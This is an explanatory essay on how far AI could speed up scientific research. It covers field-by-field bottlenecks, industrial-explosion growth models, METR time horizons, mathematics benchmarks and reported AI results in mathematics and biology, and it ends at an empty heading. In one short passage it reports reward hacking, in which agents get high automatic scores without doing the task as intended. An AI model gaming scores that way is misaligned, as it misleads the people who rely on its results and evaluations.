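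Slow adoption would delay the benefits of a new technology more than its development. The two delays are hard to separate when a technology improves only through use, as self-driving cars did.

### What sets the pace in different fields

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, the engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2025) suggests imagining any scientific problem as a pie chart of the things that slow it down, and argues that a lack of intelligence is often not the largest slice. The slices differ a great deal between fields.

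| Field | What usually sets the pace | What faster thinking could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Finding and checking proofs | Nearly everything | Long calculations that must run in order |
| Materials | Making and testing samples | The search for promising candidates | Slow reactions and tests of durability |
| Drug development | Trials in people | The number of failed candidates | The time in which a disease responds or side effects appear |
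| Particle physics | Building and running accelerators | Design and data analysis | Construction and the collection of enough collisions |
| Cosmology | Building telescopes and surveying the sky | Analysis of existing surveys | Years of observation, with only one universe to observe |

Mathematics comes closest to research at the speed of computers because it does not have to wait for physical processes such as cell growth. Software can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language. Liang describes such checking as one of the cases where the burden on people falls sharply, but being able to check a proof does not show how to find one.

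Materials research involves physical waits, but researchers can sometimes remove them. One automated system that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe cut sintering, the heating of powder until it becomes solid, from 2–6 hours to 10 minutes. Durability is harder to test quickly. Engineers can heat a battery to make it age faster, but they still have to find out whether it ages the same way as one used for fifteen years.

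In particle physics, theories have often gone untested until the necessary machines were built. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, but physicists found the particle only in 2012, using an accelerator that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had approved in 1994. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with present data, though they might help build a bigger accelerator faster.

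Cosmologists cannot run experiments on the universe. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is due to survey the southern sky for ten years, and faster analysis will not make slow changes in distant objects happen sooner. For some questions, more observation hardly helps either. The Planck satellite measured the largest patterns in the temperature of the early universe about as well as anyone can from a single sky. A better telescope would show the same patterns, and cosmologists have no other universe to compare them with.

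### Ways around slow experiments

A better mind might get by with fewer experiments, or faster ones. For a single line of research, the shortest possible time is roughly:

minimum time = number of rounds that must follow one another × time per round

Choosing experiments better reduces the number of rounds needed. Suppose a failure has 1,024 possible causes and each experiment takes 30 days. Testing one cause at a time could take 84 years, but ten experiments that each rule out half of the remaining causes would find the right one in 300 days. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one projection of a 5-fold to 20-fold gain in materials research from choosing experiments this way, which computer scientists call active learning. The gain is largest when the researcher already knows enough to divide the possibilities well.

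Running experiments in parallel can have the same effect. With enough equipment, the researcher could test all 1,024 causes at once and finish in 30 days. Likewise, if 20 candidate drugs each have an independent 10% chance of working, testing them simultaneously gives an 88% chance of at least one success in the time of a single trial. But 20 trials need 20 times as many patients, and if all the drugs rely on the same mistaken theory, they will probably fail together.

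Old data sometimes contain discoveries that nobody has noticed. In 2007, astronomers reported the first fast radio burst, a brief, powerful flash of radio waves from space, in recordings that a telescope had made in 2001. A machine that examined all the world's archives might find many more. Archives could even help with research on ageing, because some long-running health studies have kept blood samples from people whose later lives are on record, which lets researchers look for biomarkers without waiting decades. But old records cannot show the effects of a treatment that nobody had taken.

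Robotic laboratories shorten each round of experiments, but the steps between machines can use up much of the time saved. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by ordinary methods. The project's researchers thought better planning could reduce this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. A company that runs a remotely controlled laboratory claims to generate publishable data in 24 hours instead of three months, which is 90 times faster. By its own figures, however, the time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year.

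Simulation would be the most powerful way around slow experiments, because it could replace them. Results from 2025 suggest that it already works where scientists have plenty of data or a good theory, but much less well elsewhere. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regularly using an AI forecasting system, which it said outperformed its physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. But the AI system replaces calculation more than measurement, because it learned from decades of weather data and starts every forecast from new observations.

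In January 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Nature* that they had used an AI model called MatterGen to design a compound with a target stiffness of 200 gigapascals. Their collaborators made the compound and measured a stiffness of 169 gigapascals. An error of about 15% is small enough for such designs to be very useful in choosing what to make, but too large for many engineering purposes, so someone still has to make and test a sample.

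Cells proved much harder to predict. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several large AI models that predict how a cell responds when researchers change the activity of one or two of its genes. They reported that none of the models did better than very simple methods, one of which just added up the known effects of the two separate changes. Newer models may do better. But drug developers need predictions about whole patients, who are far more complicated than single cells, and trials will be hard to replace if AI cannot yet predict even cells reliably.

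A superintelligence might understand cells well enough to simulate them, but it would need measurements first to learn from and then to check its simulations. Simulation is therefore more likely to speed up biological research after some years of intensive experiments than at the start. This fits Amodei's expectation that intelligence meets hard limits at first and gradually finds ways around them.

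### How fast machines could build more machines

Many of these solutions need more equipment, such as more laboratories for parallel experiments or a larger accelerator for particle physics. If AI could only think, people would have to build this equipment at roughly the present pace. Construction would be faster in an industrial explosion, a rapid and sustained growth of physical production once machines can build more machines with little human labour.

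Davidson and Hadshar (2025) divide this process into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they describe as rough. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by watching through cameras and giving each person advice. They estimate that better work might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones might double it again. They round the combined increase to about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work, including the production of more robots and factories. In the last stage, very small machines would build things using a technology like the one Drexler proposed.

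Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how quickly robots could initially double in number. The first is based on US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about half the value of its buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take roughly two years to produce as much value as they were worth, though better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. The second estimate is based on a hypothetical robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night as well as a very productive person. It would do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly and for savings on human labour, they again estimate about a year.

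The estimates are less certain than their agreement suggests. The first doublings take "on the order of a year" in the main text, but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The world's stock of robots took six years to double most recently. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled in about two years, but their growth drew materials and workers from a much larger economy, which isn't possible when the whole economy is doubling.

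Doublings could then get faster, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three a year and a half, and the three after that nine months. If this pattern continued indefinitely, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so some limit must stop the process earlier. Fruit flies can double in number within days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest, as a rough limit on speed, that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Unlike machines, however, animals can reproduce without building mines, power stations or chip factories.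 Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one kind of equipment improves more slowly than robots, it could hold back the rest.

In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organization Coefficient Giving, calculates the fastest the economy could grow if people reinvested all output. He uses government tables of what 398 US industries buy from one another, along with data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast it wears out. The tables show how industries depend on one another. For example, making a machine takes steel, and making steel takes furnaces and ore. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. His central estimate in the third part of the series, which allows for cheaper equipment and other production methods, is a doubling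 every four to eight months.

Binder's calculation is more convincing than a comparison with rats, because it covers all the industries that would have to grow together. But it gives the maximum growth rate for an economy that has already shifted from consumer goods and services towards machines and metals. Someone who shared Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an earlier version of Binder's first part, notes that most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth.

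Some products could also be harder to double than the average. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced computer chips might be the main bottleneck, though probably not enough to prevent fairly fast growth. Another reader calculated that extracting today's amounts of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the economy produces. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, but electronics needs some gold. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* also discusses both natural resources as a limit on growth and the case for doublings every week.

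An industrial explosion could also speed up research by supplying more equipment. In the pessimistic version of the growth model, where extra thinking does little to make up for missing equipment, research effort could rise at most 3.3-fold if equipment stayed fixed. If research equipment doubled every year for ten years, it would grow 1,024-fold and research effort could rise up to about 3,400-fold, slightly more than the 2,700-fold increase needed for a century of progress in a decade. But that decade could start only when the doublings do, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to start later than rapid progress in AI. More laboratories also would not shorten experiments that depend on slow biological processes, such as aging in mice.

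### From the Earth's power to the Sun's

Energy use gives an idea of how far such growth could go. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, while the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 19 trillion times as much. Humanity's energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the Sun's output, which would take about 44 years at one doubling a year or about 1,540 years at 2% growth a year.

Growth on Earth would run into limits much sooner. The Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, only 13 doublings above present energy use. Davidson and Hadshar note that if people on Earth produced much more energy than the planet receives from the Sun, the heat would make it uninhabitable. The other 31 doublings would therefore have to take place mostly in space. Nobody knows whether machines there could double every year. They would have to find and move huge amounts of material and build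 as much in the final year as in all the years before it, and with present rockets a journey between planets takes months or years.

The 44 years are the time it would take to surround the Sun with solar collectors. A civilization could be technologically mature in this respect long before then, once it had learned how to build the collectors in space and machines that copy them.

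## Controlled tests of AI systems doing research

The growth models and Amodei's estimate both assume AI that can do nearly all the thinking in research. Several groups have given AI systems from 2025 and 2026 research tasks under fixed conditions to test how close they come to this. The systems did very well on some tasks and failed almost completely on others, and task length explains only part of the difference.

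### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known of these measures is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced as a way to express AI capabilities in terms of human ones. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents, systems that use tools and work through many steps, then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. It can be written as:

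chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the chance is 80% for a 4-hour task and about 29% for a 40-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. An agent based on GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the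 rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The last of these figures is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate an agent's horizon only if the agent fails enough of the tasks. METR (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people 8 hours or longer, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

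METR published new results in November 2026, using much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Long tasks are expensive to time, and METR uses expert estimates where it has no reliable human times, so a horizon of a week is probably less certain than one of an hour.

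Errors in human completion times affect the trend in AI time horizons less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

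The trend could still be biased if better professionals did the harder tasks, because their faster times would make those tasks look too short. AI would then have improved faster than METR estimated. ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether this happened.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 fell within this 2-to-30-minute range, but the growth since then did not, so the criticism does little to weaken the evidence for the recent trend.

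### From a work week to a research project

A six-month research project takes one person about 1,000 hours, or 26 work weeks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from one week to 26 in about 17 months. Reaching the 24 months of thinking in Hebenstreit and colleagues' example project would take about two years. These horizons are for a 50% success rate, and with b equal to 1, an 80% rate would take two more doublings, or another seven months.

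This extrapolation assumes that a research project is like a very long METR task, which is doubtful. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most researchers face vague goals and rely on unwritten knowledge. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would often be faster. A long project also differs from many short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

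Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of further differences between its tasks and real work. A program scores every task, agents do not have to cooperate or compete with other agents, and few tasks require them to use a limited resource efficiently. He concludes that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. But the time horizons in those fields were different, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

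Companies' own records suggest that the gap is large even in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on this work was a few hours rather than a week. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the 80% horizon projected from benchmarks is 33 times longer than the real one at OpenAI. If that gap stayed constant, it would amount to five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that it is widening, which would make the delay longer.

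### Sixty-eight open problems in mathematics

Mathematics allows a direct test of original research, because software can check a proof that nobody has seen before. In September 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, set up such a test using problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on these problems, chose 68 of the 652 still open in August (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

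Each AI model had one attempt at each problem, which ended when it had used $300 or worked for 72 hours. The model had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, one in 15 hours and the other in 16. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

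Epoch AI also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Counting all attempts, the model solved five problems at least once:

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
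| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, but the successful ones account for only about $5,000 of this. The rest went to failed attempts, including 172 at problems that the model never solved. Knowing in advance which problems the model could solve would have saved most of the cost.

The requirement to use Lean may make the model look weaker than it is. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, its ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. This was mainly because the proof relied on a result that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find the right idea and still run out of money before finishing the formal proof.

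Within weeks, by 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Although a correct proof by an AI system shows that AI can solve a problem, failure on a $300 budget is only weak evidence that it can't.

### Open questions and clear goals

Most research questions can't be put in a form that a program can check, so Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used human judges in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two good but unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

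The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the authors rejected both results. Another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, performed similarly on one of the papers.

This design avoids two common problems, because the agents could not find the answer in a published paper and the judges knew the question far better than an ordinary reviewer would. But the judges had written the original papers, and may have been harder to convince with an approach unlike their own. The study also used only two papers, and both models it tested have since had stronger successors. It is good evidence that an agent can build and run experiments and still fail to answer a research question, but weak evidence about how often agents fail.

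Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues got a much more encouraging result in August 2026, when automated researchers reduced ten failures that people had already identified in AI models. The automated researchers therefore did not have to decide what was worth studying, and progress meant making a failure less common.

The clarity of the goal probably explains part of the difference, but these two studies cannot show how much because they also differ in how hard the questions were and what the judges demanded. A better comparison would give the same agents the same research question twice, once open-ended and once with a measurable target.

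The Erdős problems show that a clear goal is not enough by itself. Each problem was a precise statement to prove or disprove, yet GPT-6 Astra failed at 66 of 68 in the main test. A clear goal helps more if the researcher can also measure progress towards it. Lean does not accept a partial proof, and a promising approach may fail at the last step. By contrast, a researcher trying to reduce a failure that occurs in 40% of cases can see if the rate falls to 35% and then to 20%.

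Speeding up software offers the same advantage. Anthropic has repeatedly tested its models by giving them code that trains a small AI model and asking them to make it faster. In about a year, the average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold. An hour-long training run would take 20 minutes after a 3-fold speed-up and just over a minute after a 52-fold one.

This is a favourable case for AI because the running time provides an automatic score. The model can change the code, run it, keep the change if it helps, and repeat this many times without a person judging the results. The size of the gain also depends on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already spent years optimizing the code that trains the largest models, so it probably has less room for improvement.

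Speeding up such code 52-fold would speed up research as a whole by much less. If running the code takes half of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law a 3-fold speed-up of the code makes the project 1.5 times faster, and a 52-fold speed-up makes it just under twice as fast.

Automatic scores can also mislead. Agents sometimes find a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended, which is known as reward hacking. METR searches its results for this and has several people review the suspicious cases. METR also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. A system's automatic score may therefore improve faster than its ability to do the work the score is meant to measure.

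### Novices in a laboratory

The tests above all took place on computers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Both groups attempted the same series of biology tasks between June and August 2025.

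The trial's main measure was the share of people who completed the core series of tasks, which was 5.2% (about four people) in the AI group and 6.6% (about five) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues later combined the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than two and a half times as likely. The result is stronger evidence against an enormous benefit from the models of mid-2025 than against a useful one.

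The trial is still important evidence, because AI models had been scoring well on written tests of biology. Besides knowing what to do, people doing laboratory work need manual skill and have to notice when something has gone wrong. A model that receives only a novice's description may not have enough information to help. Trained scientists or laboratory robots might benefit more than novices did, and newer models might help more, but the trial did not test any of these.

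### Choosing problems and waiting for results

In the tests described so far, people chose what the AI worked on. METR's November update came closer to testing how well AI can make that choice. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers scored the designs. Designing a useful test requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is much like choosing a research problem.

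METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they had improved at designing tests. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This improvement makes it hard to argue that AI will always lack judgement, but such ratings do not give a doubling time to extrapolate. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

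Weak judgement would matter more in a long project than in a short one. An agent that picks a bad question might waste only a day on a short task, but in a laboratory it might waste two years and a large budget, and nobody may notice the mistake until the results arrive.

The tests also leave out long experiments. Agents had up to 72 hours for each Erdős problem in the main test and six days for each question in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Neither project required them to keep animals healthy for a year or to decide whether an unexpected measurement justified starting again. Fully testing whether AI could run a two-year experiment would take two years, and by then newer models would have replaced the ones being tested.

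Researchers could get some of the answer sooner by adapting Kirgis and colleagues' method. They could give an agent the plan and early data of a long experiment that has finished but whose results are unpublished, ask it what to do next, and compare its decisions with what the scientists eventually learned. This would test the agent's judgement without the wait, but it could not show the outcome of an experiment that the agent wanted to run and the scientists never did.

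## What AI has contributed to science so far

Outside these tests, AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where researchers do not have to wait for experiments. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced solutions to hundreds of open problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven. Independent mathematicians have checked some of the proofs thoroughly and others hardly at all.

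### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal system had proved that it can. The system found a vortex that spirals towards a point and stretches along its axis. Its speed grows without limit while its energy stays finite.

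According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a version of Navier–Stokes without viscosity. It then put about 10,000 agents to work on Navier–Stokes itself. They found a proof in 88 hours, after exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing roughly 130 billion tokens, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about a hundred years of work in total, each averaging only 41 tokens a second. That is slower than GPT-6 Astra usually writes, so OpenAI got its speed from the number of agents.

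The Clay Institute's description of the Navier-Stokes problem lets a solver prove any one of four statements. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D, which allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid. A proof of either would satisfy the institute's wording, but many mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without such a force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper in which they claim to prove that it can. When Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) appeared, the pair had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on, and nobody outside the team had reported checking the proof.

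OpenAI's Lean proof is strong evidence, but Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in it. Someone still has to check that this statement accurately expresses the original problem. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team also found that the argument in the Lean code does not match the one in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof that mathematicians are reading in the paper is not the one that Lean checked.

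### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems in most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of problems.

| | Problems |
|---|---|
| OpenAI gave the model | 4,000 |
| The model produced a result that OpenAI released | 372 |
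| OpenAI claims a full solution | 234 |
| OpenAI claims a solution of special cases only | 100 |
| The result comes with a complete Lean proof | 156 |

OpenAI therefore claims full solutions to about 6% of the problems it posed. The number of Lean proofs is uncertain because Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives 127. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

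Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and has revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. But more than half of the results had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain problems.

OpenAI says the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000 per result. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every result it released. That is still far less than the months or years a mathematician might spend on one such problem.

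However, nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the work. The company says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people to treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. His caution seems sensible, since the publicly available GPT-6 Astra solved only 2 of 68 problems in the main FrontierMath Erdős test.

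Some of the results are clearly important if correct. The Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich told Roberts, in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'*, that if a human had produced one of the proofs, "it would be an instant Fields Medal". Other papers are very hard to use. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who found the solution to one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

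OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released proofs of two of them. The third concerns the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium problems. It asks whether a theory that physicists use to describe elementary particles has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists, but it gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Other mathematicians cannot check the proof until then.

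### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked of the major results, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came from Anthropic. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that certain zeros of a function, now called the zeta function, all lie on one line. Their positions determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from the usual estimate. On 20 November 2026, the same day as the second Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude.

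A day later, the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that two independent tools found Alpöge's theorem identical to this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original could not have affected their results.

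Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks also passed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. The shorter version passed the same kinds of checks a day later.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has been writing a guide with help from three AI systems. His 265-page draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not prove any of them outright. Alpöge chose the general approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that he had not mastered, and he warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Machines can use the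 theorem in further proofs immediately, but people who hope to learn a new method from it must wait for someone to explain it.

The speed surprised people who follow the field. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

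The Clay Institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December the institute had not decided whether a proof that relied so heavily on AI could win.

The 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis stayed open are a poor measure of how much progress its proof represents. Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had published results that assume it. The proof establishes those results, but it will change what people can build only if its methods lead to something new.

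In late November, OpenAI claimed to have proved that no method of multiplying matrices can beat one it had announced in October, at least in the model of computation it studied. AI systems spend much of their computing on matrix multiplication, but Globes' *מאות שנות מחקר, שבוע של תגליות* describes the advance as theoretical and unlikely to lower computing costs immediately.

### From protein structures to medicines

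A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes in a blind test almost as accurately as experiments could measure them. By July 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times the number of structures that laboratories had determined. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

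AlphaFold depended on slow experimental work, because it learned from protein structures that biologists had determined in laboratories over half a century. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Methods*, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with X-ray measurements and found that even very confident predictions were sometimes wrong in places. They recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses, which can speed up experiments but do not replace them.

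Researchers have since used AI to design biological molecules as well as to predict their shapes. In 2025, a team at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The team tested about 300 designs in the laboratory and found 16 that worked, a remarkable result for whole genomes. It could not have identified those 16 without the tests.

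In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Claude may still have contributed something new, but if the group is right, the discovery took years of work beyond the time Claude spent on it.

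In 2025, Google's AI co-scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent about a decade reaching the same explanation and had not yet published it. *New Scientist* later pointed out that the researchers had given the system one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. The system had usefully connected published findings, but it had not replicated the group's decade of research.

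Drugs designed with AI still need years of testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug against a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to go from the target to a candidate drug. Trials in people began in 2021, and *Nature Medicine* published the results of a mid-stage trial with 71 patients in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial has to confirm the benefit.

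In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two large late-stage trials, the kind regulators normally require before they approve a drug. Zasocitinib's designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, so it is debatable whether AI designed it. At the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug that was clearly designed by AI.

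Madura Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, a rate well above the usual one. But only 4 of 10 had passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, and that is about normal. AI may so far have been better at designing safe molecules than at finding out what causes a disease, though ten drugs are too few to be sure. The faster trials that Amodei expects would require drugs that work much better.

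### AI's share of AI research

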